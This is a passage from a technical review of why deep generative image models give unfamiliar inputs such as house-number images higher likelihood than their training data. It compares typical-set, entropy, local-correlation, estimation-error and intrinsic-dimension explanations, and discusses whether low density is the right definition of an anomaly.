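Serrà and colleagues drew single-colour images and random noise from the same uniform distribution, so any given pixel has the same mean and variance in both datasets. This variance is larger than CIFAR-10's, so by the variance formula both datasets should receive a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. The noise did, but the single-colour images received the highest likelihood of all. The models were not constant-volume flows, so this result doesn't contradict the derivation, but it shows that variance at each pixel can't explain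 the general pattern. The two datasets differ only in how their pixels vary together, which also makes the single-colour images easy to compress.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, explain that a lossless compressor built from a model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store x, so bits per dimension measure compressed file size. Their PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, would store CIFAR-10 images at 3.12 bits per dimension, CelebA faces at 3.33 and house numbers at 2.13. Such low values on unfamiliar images are bad for detecting anomalies but useful for compression, since a compressor should work on images unlike those it was built from.

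Serrà and colleagues found that images with smaller compressed sizes tend to receive higher likelihood. Across all the datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Results were similar with all three compressors they tried. They concluded that complexity, measured by compressed size, accounts for most of the variation in likelihood, and they used compressed size to correct the score.

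The correlations are so strong partly because the pool ranges from single-colour images to pure noise. On photographs, the two scores diverge. Against CelebA, for example, file size had an AUROC of 0.414 and Glow's likelihood 0.621, so the model had learned something about CIFAR-10 that PNG compression doesn't capture.

Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They averaged random noise over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then 4 × 4, and so on up to the whole image, and enlarged the results to the original size. Likelihood rose at every step. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because averaging also shrinks the variance, which would also be expected to raise likelihood. Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks divides the variance by four, and averaging over the whole image leaves something close to plain grey.

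### Newer models

Diffusion models have much better likelihoods than Glow, but when trained on CIFAR-10 they also assign higher likelihood to SVHN images. Kamkari and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.064 from a diffusion model in this setting, almost the same as their flow's 0.063. With SVHN as the normal data, the diffusion model reached 0.996. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used the variational bound instead of the probability-flow likelihood and obtained 0.091 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also reports higher likelihoods for SVHN from another diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

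Inversions found in flows do not always occur in diffusion models. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, Kamkari and colleagues' flow had an AUROC of 0.085 against Omniglot, while their diffusion model reached 0.952. Against MNIST, the diffusion model still inverted, but less severely (0.240, compared with 0.073 for the flow).

Results on CelebA are harder to interpret. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Kamkari and colleagues' two models scored 0.391 and 0.360, whereas Glow had scored above 0.6 in both earlier studies. Kamkari and colleagues used a cropped and simplified version of the faces, which may explain the difference. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that resizing can matter even more. One detector, which doesn't use likelihood, separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images, because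 enlarging blurs them. When they shrank the higher-resolution images instead, the AUROC dropped to 0.502.

Papers from the past two years still report the problem. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, reproduced the inversion with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple images in rectified flows, a recent kind of continuous flow that learns to carry noise to data along nearly straight paths. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treats the inversion as an open problem for normalizing flows. Most of this evidence comes from small images. Inversion is rare in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this contrast.

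Kamkari and colleagues also scored images that the models had generated. These samples almost always received lower likelihoods than both the real training data and the unfamiliar images. This happened even with models trained on MNIST, which correctly rank real digits above unfamiliar images. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 generates images that resemble CIFAR-10 photographs and never house numbers, yet it gives house numbers a higher likelihood than its own samples.

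## Why do unfamiliar inputs receive high likelihood?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the inversion. They disagree mostly about whether house numbers really have high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, or whether the model gets the density wrong where it has seen no data.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, samples may never come near the densest point of a distribution. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared draws from N(0,1), each averaging 1, so samples lie about √3072 = 55.4 from the centre. Fewer than one in 10,000 is more than 3 units closer or further away.

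In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 lower than at the centre. The log-density at the centre is therefore 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at an average sample, which is a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷ in density. Samples almost never land near the centre because the volume there is so small. The volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55.

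Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that image models behave in the same way. Images of house numbers would then lie, like the centre of the Gaussian, in a region of high density that holds almost no probability. Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which consists of inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy H, the average negative log-likelihood of its samples. The set therefore excludes inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely.

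Their typicality test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

| (average of −log p(x) over the batch) − H |

They estimate H from the training images, which worked better than using the model's own samples. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches of size M from held-out normal images and choose the value that 99% of them fall below. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected when using Glow. The test also rejected 0% to 2% of normal batches. NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces.

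| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

Larger batches make detection easier because averaging cancels much of the variation between images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2020) object that in most applications inputs don't arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely unfamiliar.

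The test also fails when normal and abnormal inputs have similar likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST images almost the same likelihoods as clothing images, and the test rejected 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were closer to the training average than those of held-out faces.

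The successes are only weak evidence for the typical-set explanation. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same average likelihood, rejected 44% of SVHN batches of 2, about the same as the typicality test. A more direct check of the Gaussian geometry, which measured how far each latent vector lay from the expected radius, did much worse. It rejected 9% of SVHN batches of 2 and 35% of batches of 25.

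The size of the inversion is also a problem for the Gaussian analogy. When a Gaussian of any shape is fitted to photographs by maximum likelihood, the log-density at its peak is higher than the photographs' average by half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per dimension. Under Glow, SVHN's house numbers scored an average of 1.075 bits per dimension higher than the photographs. Glow's density must therefore have sharper peaks than a Gaussian's, and the analogy doesn't explain why house numbers fall on them.

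### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. If p is the model's density and q is the distribution of the test inputs, then

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

The average log-likelihood of inputs drawn from a distribution q falls as the KL divergence from q to the model's distribution grows. It also falls as the entropy H(q) grows, which measures how varied the inputs are and does not depend on the model. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore receive a higher average log-likelihood than normal ones if their entropy is low enough to offset their larger divergence.

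Suppose the model is exactly right, with p = N(0,1), and the unfamiliar inputs follow q = N(0, 0.1²), a much narrower curve with the same centre.

| Test inputs | KL divergence from p | Entropy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 0 | 1.419 | −1.419 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | 1.808 | −0.884 | −0.924 |

The narrow distribution pays a penalty of 1.808, but its entropy is 2.303 lower, so it comes out 0.495 ahead. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative because densities can exceed one.)

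Unfamiliar inputs can score higher on average even if most of them don't score higher than normal inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean. If the log-likelihood of a random unfamiliar input minus that of a random normal one has a positive mean μ and variance σ², the unfamiliar input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². With 3,072 independent copies of the example above, μ is about 1,521 and σ about 39, so the probability is at least 99.9%.

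The Glow averages from the previous section show roughly how large these effects are in real images. If each model's average on its own held-out images (2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN, 3.464 for CIFAR-10) is close to the dataset's entropy, SVHN's entropy is 1.407 bits lower than CIFAR-10's. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 bits on SVHN, so the penalty for unfamiliarity was only 0.332 bits, less than a quarter of the entropy difference. Both estimates are approximate because a model's average can only overestimate the entropy.

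An experiment with noise supports this account over the variance analysis. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images, and Glow then gave them lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The noise only raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the variance analysis would still predict higher likelihoods for SVHN. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance implies that 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which is between one and two pixel levels.) The noise has a large effect on entropy, however. Noise of this size has an entropy of about 2.75 bits per dimension on its own, so no model could average fewer bits than that on the noisy images.

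Kim uses this effect to detect abnormal inputs, perturbing an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal examples. The added entropy restores the expected order, in which normal inputs receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The order was also correct when the flow received only noise instead of the input, so in that case the information about familiarity must have come from the stored examples.

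The entropy account's main weakness is that it assumes the two distributions have the same support, meaning the set of inputs that can occur. If house numbers never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. The KL divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and say that poor model fit may be part of the problem, since real models give these images finite log-likelihoods. The identity also doesn't explain why the penalty for house numbers is so small.

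### Local pixel correlations

In images of house numbers, as in photographs, a pixel usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbours, so a model that has learned this from photographs can apply it to house numbers.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced how this happens inside a flow. Its coupling layers use some pixels to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the others:

y = (x + t) × exp(s)

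A larger s raises the volume term, so training favours it. But it also pushes y away from zero, which lowers the latent term, unless x + t is already small. The network therefore learns to make −t an accurate prediction of x. If the prediction is off by about 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by 10 and still produce values near 1, which adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log-likelihood. If it is off by about 0.01, the layer can multiply the error by 100, which adds 4.6. In effect, an image gets a high likelihood when the layers can predict its pixels from one another.

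Many flows use a checkerboard pattern, in which the network predicts each pixel from its neighbours. This lets a flow trained only on clothing easily predict the pixels of handwritten digits. The scales by which the flow multiplied pixel values were especially large in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which helps explain why simple images receive high likelihood.

The mechanism is also consistent with results from the constant-volume version of Glow, which still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. Because this version has no scaling, the small remainder left by an accurate prediction raises the latent term instead of the volume term. In ordinary Glow, the volume term dominates. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by likelihood and found a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the latent term.

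Kirichenko and colleagues also tried hiding neighbouring pixels. One layer predicted the bottom half of each image from the top half, the next predicted the top from the bottom, and so on. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but later layers reproduced even the digits almost perfectly. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer recovered it, since no network trained on clothing could guess half of a digit from the other half.

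To block both shortcuts, they forced the network that computes shifts and scales to pass its information through a narrow layer with as few as 10 values. The likelihood of digits then fell below that of clothing, which stayed the same. A flow trained on CelebA also improved, but still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that training data had little effect on how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. They trained separate models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the rank correlation between any two models' likelihoods for the same images was above 0.96. Small Glow models trained only on patches of 8 × 8 pixels had correlations above 0.95 with the full models. Even a histogram of the differences between each pixel and the average of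 its surroundings produced scores with a correlation above 0.83.

Another experiment separated appearance from content by combining two images. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which describe how strong its fine and coarse patterns are, and phases, which describe where those patterns lie. A mixed image looks like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated much more strongly with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes (above 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the other image).

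Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the idea directly by building a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from earlier ones no more than three rows or columns away. The table compares its bits per dimension with those of a full PixelCNN. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
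| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The local model gives SVHN an advantage of 1.12 bits over CIFAR-10. The full model has also learned the larger structure of photographs, which helps it on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, and this reduces the advantage by only 0.13 bits. The likelihood contains the information a detector needs, but the much larger contribution from local patterns outweighs it.

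Architecture affects how strongly a model relies on these patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional blocks, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting MNIST images rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the model fitted FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9.

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) identify another cause in the design of flows and VAEs. These models usually map inputs to a latent distribution with a single peak, but real datasets often form separate clusters. A continuous mapping can't split one peak into fully separate clusters, so it leaves some density between them.

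In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow with one latent peak gave the normal data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and points in the gap between the clusters −4.87. With two latent peaks, the points in the gap averaged −40.11. Glow and VAE models trained on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST also gave digits much lower likelihood with two peaks than with one. But when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a single-peak model on trousers alone, it still gave digits high likelihood, so separate clusters can't be the whole cause. They add that this kind of distortion could put unfamiliar inputs inside the model's typical set, where the typicality test would accept them.

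The evidence for local correlations as an explanation is strong, partly because researchers have changed the model and measured the effect on likelihoods. However, Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, and the inversion also occurs in diffusion models, which have none. Local correlations also don't explain why a model never generates the images it gives such high likelihood.

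### Estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the models. They think it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number, even with infinitely many samples. The true density of such images would then be zero, and any high likelihood a model gave them would be an error. They acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested.

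Their worked example shows how such an error can escape notice. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal items, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 unfamiliar items that never occur. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the normal items and 1% evenly over the unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar item then has probability 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, while each normal item has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model ranks every unfamiliar item as more likely than every normal one, but its average negative log-likelihood on normal data is 13.8256, only slightly above the 13.8155 of the true distribution.

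With only 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to cause the same inversion, and the average rises to 13.8156. Zhang and colleagues think simple images are a small group in this sense, because far fewer combinations of pixels produce smooth patterns than textured ones.

They raise three objections to the typical-set explanation, which they read as a claim about the true data distribution, though they note that Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set. One is that if house numbers have high density under the true distribution, the supports of the two datasets overlap, so no detector can separate them perfectly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the unavoidable error can be tiny. For example, N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.1²) overlap everywhere, but given 3,072 independent draws from one of them, a detector that knew both distributions would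 almost never pick the wrong one.

If the supports of normal and anomalous data overlapped, a wrong model could also detect anomalies better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and its samples as the normal data. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 of those samples for only 50 epochs. It fitted the samples worse than the true density did (3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45) but separated them better from CelebA (AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96). They take this possibility as a reason to doubt that the supports of real datasets overlap.

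Montazeran and Köthe found that partly trained flows detected unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. This doesn't settle whether the supports overlap, because even a fully trained flow is imperfect. Further training can improve its fit to normal images while making its errors elsewhere worse.

The third objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, since all heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times more probable than the sequence it replaced. Small size and high probability therefore can't be the reason to flag all heads as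 abnormal. Expecting anomalies to look like all heads would be a better reason, but that assumption about anomalies doesn't come from the distribution of normal data.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result. For any score computed from a single input, and under a mild condition, there are unfamiliar distributions that the score can't distinguish from normal data, even if the model is perfect. For example, normal data might follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, while anomalies are points from the same Gaussian with the sign of the second coordinate flipped whenever it differs from the sign of the first. The anomalies occupy only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the centre, and so their densities under the model, have the same distribution as those of normal data. Likelihood therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does the typicality score, which depends only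 on likelihood.

The typicality test's successes may also have a different explanation. If a model gives some unfamiliar images too much density, their likelihoods will be further from the training average than those of normal images. The test would then be correcting for a known error in the model, and house numbers need not have high density in the true distribution.

Experiments with negative training support the view that the errors are avoidable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows learned to separate them. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ without lowering its likelihood on the normal images. So there are models that fit the normal data equally well without the inversion, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Kirichenko and colleagues give a possible mathematical reason, which is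 that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values at every training point and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points.

Estimation error is a broad diagnosis, however. It means that models assign the wrong density to house numbers, but it doesn't explain why they so consistently err in favour of simple images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood is responsible, so their account is close to the one based on local correlations.

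### High density with little mass

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give images a very high density yet never generate them. Their account depends on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary around a point. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a thread has 1, although both exist in three-dimensional space. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones.

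Their example is a model that mixes two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The normal component is a thin sheet, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is much smaller than σ. The outlier component is a thin thread, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε, and it holds only a small share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of each component is its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, times a constant. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, this gives:

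| Component | Weight | Product of standard deviations | Density at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (sheet) | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 634 |
| Outlier (thread) | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 6,349 |

At its centre, the thread is ten times denser than the sheet, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread because the sheet occupies 10,000 times as much volume. In general, the thread is denser whenever ε is less than about σδ.

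The effect can be far more extreme in images because they have so many dimensions. Each direction in which the outliers vary less than the normal data multiplies their density by σ/ε, the ratio of the two spreads. If that ratio is 10 in 100 such directions, outliers can hold only 10⁻⁹⁰ of the probability, so little that the model would in practice never generate one, and still be about 10¹⁰ times denser than the normal data.

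The account also explains why the inversion occurs only when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the normal data. If the unfamiliar data varied in more directions, it would occupy a larger volume. High density over that volume would add up to a large share of the probability, and the model would generate those images. The model can assign high density to images it doesn't generate only where the volume is small, as it is for simpler data.

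Kamkari and colleagues checked this with models trained on FashionMNIST. Digits had higher likelihoods than clothing, but the estimated intrinsic dimension around them was lower, and the two quantities together separated the datasets clearly. The corrections discussed later include a detector based on this pair. The dimension estimates are uncertain. For diffusion models, the estimator they used gives very different values for images than established methods do, and they suggest that their detector works because it needs only the ranking of the dimensions.

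They agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, and that the high-density region contains little probability. But they reject poor fit as the cause of the inversion, because it also appears when they compare unfamiliar images with samples from the model. A model by definition describes the distribution of its own samples perfectly, so a mismatch between the model and the training data can't affect that comparison.

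This evidence doesn't refute the estimation-error account. In the example with a million items, nearly all the model's samples are normal items, each with probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the unfamiliar items are also more probable than those samples. The low likelihood of generated images is a sign of poor fit, since a perfect model would give them the same range of likelihoods as real training images.

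Kamkari and colleagues suggest a cause for this in flows, based on the work of Schirrmeister and colleagues. A flow assumes that the latent values encoding fine detail have a standard deviation of 1, and in generated images they do, because the model draws them that way. In real images, including the training data, these values cluster much more tightly around zero, which inflates the likelihood of familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Kamkari and colleagues know of no conclusive explanation for the same pattern in diffusion models.

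### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of the explanations cover different parts of the problem. The entropy identity is arithmetic and holds for any model that gives the unfamiliar images a positive density, as flows always do. It shows that a small KL penalty is enough for an inversion. Local correlations explain why the penalty for house numbers is small, and the geometric account explains why the model can give house numbers high likelihood without generating them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, Kamkari describes the last two explanations as complementary in this way.

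The typical-set account is compatible with the geometric and estimation-error accounts if it describes only the model. Images of house numbers would then lie in a region where the model's density is high but the total probability is small, as in the geometric account. The typical-set account conflicts with the estimation-error account only if it also implies that the true CIFAR-10 distribution has high density at these images. The strong version of the entropy account, in which even a perfect model would show the inversion, implies the same.

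The dispute between Kamkari and colleagues and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath is partly about terminology. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a good model can depart from the true density in a region of small volume, which is the error in the example with a million items. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, such an error seems more likely than a true density that favours house numbers, although no experiment can rule out the latter. Diffusion models fit photographs far better than Glow but invert the ranking of these two datasets just as badly, so better overall fit hasn't removed the error.

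None of the five accounts fully explains a recent finding that models can still assign the highest likelihood to simple images after training on a single complex one. Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest likelihood, a visually complex photograph, and compared how these models and the originals ranked the CIFAR-10 test images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow, depending on the length of training, and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence.

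Even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48 with the fully trained model, so part of this preference is built into Glow. An untrained iGPT had a correlation of only 0.03, so its preference must come from training, which can produce it even with a single complex image. By contrast, PixelCNN++ trained on one image had a correlation of only 0.13 and seemed to favour images with similar colours and textures. Lu and colleagues regard the cause of the general preference as an open problem.

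## Is low density the right definition of abnormal?

Suppose a detector had the exact density of the normal data, so that none of the estimation errors behind likelihood inversion could occur. Its ranking would still depend on how someone chose to record the data. Take payments whose logarithm X follows N(0,1), and let Y = exp(X) be the payment itself, in units of the median payment. The change-of-variables formula that flows use gives the density of Y:

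p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx| = p_X(x) / exp(x)

Exponentiating spreads large payments out, which lowers their density, and packs small ones together, which raises it.

| x (log of payment) | y (payment) | Density of x | Density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.089 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.242 | 0.658 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.079 | 0.013 |

The payment at x = 0 has a higher density than the one at x = −1 on the log scale, but a lower density in plain units.

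The choice of scale also changes which payments a detector flags. On the log scale, the detector is the one from the first section's worked example, which catches 85% of anomalies from N(3,1), here large payments. In plain units, the 5% of normal payments with the lowest density have x below −3.65 or above 1.65, and flagging payments in that range catches 91% of the same anomalies. If the anomalies are small payments, from N(−3,1), the log-scale detector still catches 85%, but the plain-unit detector catches only 26%. Both detectors use exact densities and raise the same number of false alarms.

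### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh base a general objection on this dependence. They note that a picture of a cat still shows a cat when converted to another file format or encrypted, so a perfect classifier should give it the same label. They argue that anomaly detection should likewise give the same result, given unlimited data and model capacity, under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Density meets this requirement for a change of units but not for most other changes.

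Density becomes useless under a change of variables that replaces each x with the share of normal data below it. For N(0,1), 0 becomes 0.5 and 1.96 becomes 0.975. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every input has a density of exactly 1. The same happens in several dimensions if each coordinate is replaced with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. The typicality test also fails, because every input's log-density now equals the average.

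A second construction gives any input any density. Choose a desired density s(x) that never gets too close to zero, leave all the coordinates except the last unchanged, and replace the last by

∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, taken from 0 to x_D

This stretches the last axis by a factor of p/s at each point. Stretching divides the density by the same factor, so p becomes s. For example, an input's density drops from 0.4 to 0.1 if the axis around it stretches fourfold.

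Le Lan and Dinh's third construction needs at least two dimensions and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It swaps a chosen input in a dense region with one in a sparse region, using a twist that affects only a limited area in suitable coordinates. Knowing that features follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to tell which inputs are outliers.

The swap leaves the distribution of normal data unchanged, so any detector that depends only on that distribution and satisfies the invariance principle must classify both inputs the same way. Since the construction works for any two inputs inside the region where normal data can fall, the detector must accept all of them or flag all of them. The principle thus rules out every useful detector of this kind, including those based on distances to neighbours rather than density. One can conclude that detection needs information beyond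 the normal data, as Le Lan and Dinh do, or that the principle is too strong.

They also give an example in ordinary pixel values, without any contrived map. They generated 15,625 coloured pixels, of which nearly all are shades of black, about 16 are white, and one or two are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels spread over a volume 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so the two groups have the same density, about 0.001. Only the dark grey pixels, which look almost black, have a lower one. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.)

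### The ratio behind the best test

If the distribution of anomalies were known as well, there would be a best way to rank inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies it as the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)

At any false alarm rate, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most anomalies, so ranking by the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. The ratio can satisfy the invariance principle because it uses a second distribution. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

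A density score uses only the denominator of the ratio of anomaly density to normal-data density. Bishop had already noted that this is enough if anomalies are uniformly distributed, because the numerator is then constant. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends the result to AUROC. Ranking by low density is optimal when the ratio rises as the density of normal data falls. Any two inputs with the same density under the normal data must therefore also have the same density under the anomalies, and a uniform anomaly distribution meets this condition.

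Other anomaly distributions can also meet this condition. If normal data follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow the wider N(0, 3²), the ratio is ⅓ exp(4x²/9). It grows with distance from zero as the density of normal data falls, so ranking by density is again the best possible. If anomalies instead follow the narrower N(0, 0.1²), the ratio is 10 exp(−49.5x²), and the best test flags the inputs closest to zero first, which reverses the density ranking.

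The uniform assumption explains the results for payments. Anomalies that are uniform in plain units, up to some maximum, have a density proportional to exp(x) on the log scale, so most of them are large payments. Using plain units in a detector implicitly assumes anomalies are distributed this way, so the detector does well on large payments and badly on small ones.

The assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed is stranger for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like television static. Likelihood detects such noise perfectly, even in models that rank house numbers as more normal than photographs. House numbers are smooth images, which a uniform distribution over pixels almost never produces. Density in pixel space is therefore the ideal score for detecting random noise, which hardly any users need to detect.

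Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates can always make the anomalies uniform, but leave the proof to future work. Le Lan and Dinh's uniform map nearly provides one. Applying it to the anomalies instead of the normal data gives the normal data a density of p(x | normal)/p(x | anomaly) in the new coordinates, provided anomalies can occur anywhere that normal inputs can. Ranking by low density is then the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio. But constructing the map requires the distribution of anomalies, and anyone who had that could compute the ratio directly.

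### Better density models that detect worse

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to generative models. A model of normal data estimates how dense the data are around x, whereas a detector needs to know how likely it is that x came from somewhere else. In their simplest example, normal data follow N(0,1), anomalies follow N(2,1), and the model is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable centre μ. The AUROC for each centre follows from the same calculation as in the first section's worked example:

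| Centre of the model | Average log-likelihood lost on normal data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| far to the left | unlimited | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.145 |

The exact model detects anomalies less well than a model whose centre has been moved away from them. The shifted model ranks inputs almost purely by how large they are, as the likelihood ratio does. But a model centred at 1 does no better than guessing, even though it fits the normal data exactly as well as one centred at −1. A misfit helps only if it goes in the right direction, and choosing the direction requires knowing where the anomalies are.

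Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one cluster per class, to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for ImageNet photographs. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable and independent. The mixture fitted the normal features worse at every step, but its AUROC for detecting photographs from other categories kept rising.

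They also trained RealNVP, an early normalizing flow, in several sizes on CelebA faces and tested each on CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit detected the CIFAR-10 images poorly. As the fit improved, AUROC did not improve steadily and eventually fell.

In their last test, Li and colleagues scored images by the denoising loss of a diffusion transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on images of textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

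The example with two bell curves is stronger evidence about the definition of "abnormal" than the experiments with neural networks, because its density is exact. The failures in the neural network experiments could come from estimation error, from using density as a score, or from both. A flow that fits faces better may still estimate density less accurately around CIFAR-10 images, and the diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood.

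### Coordinates in particle physics

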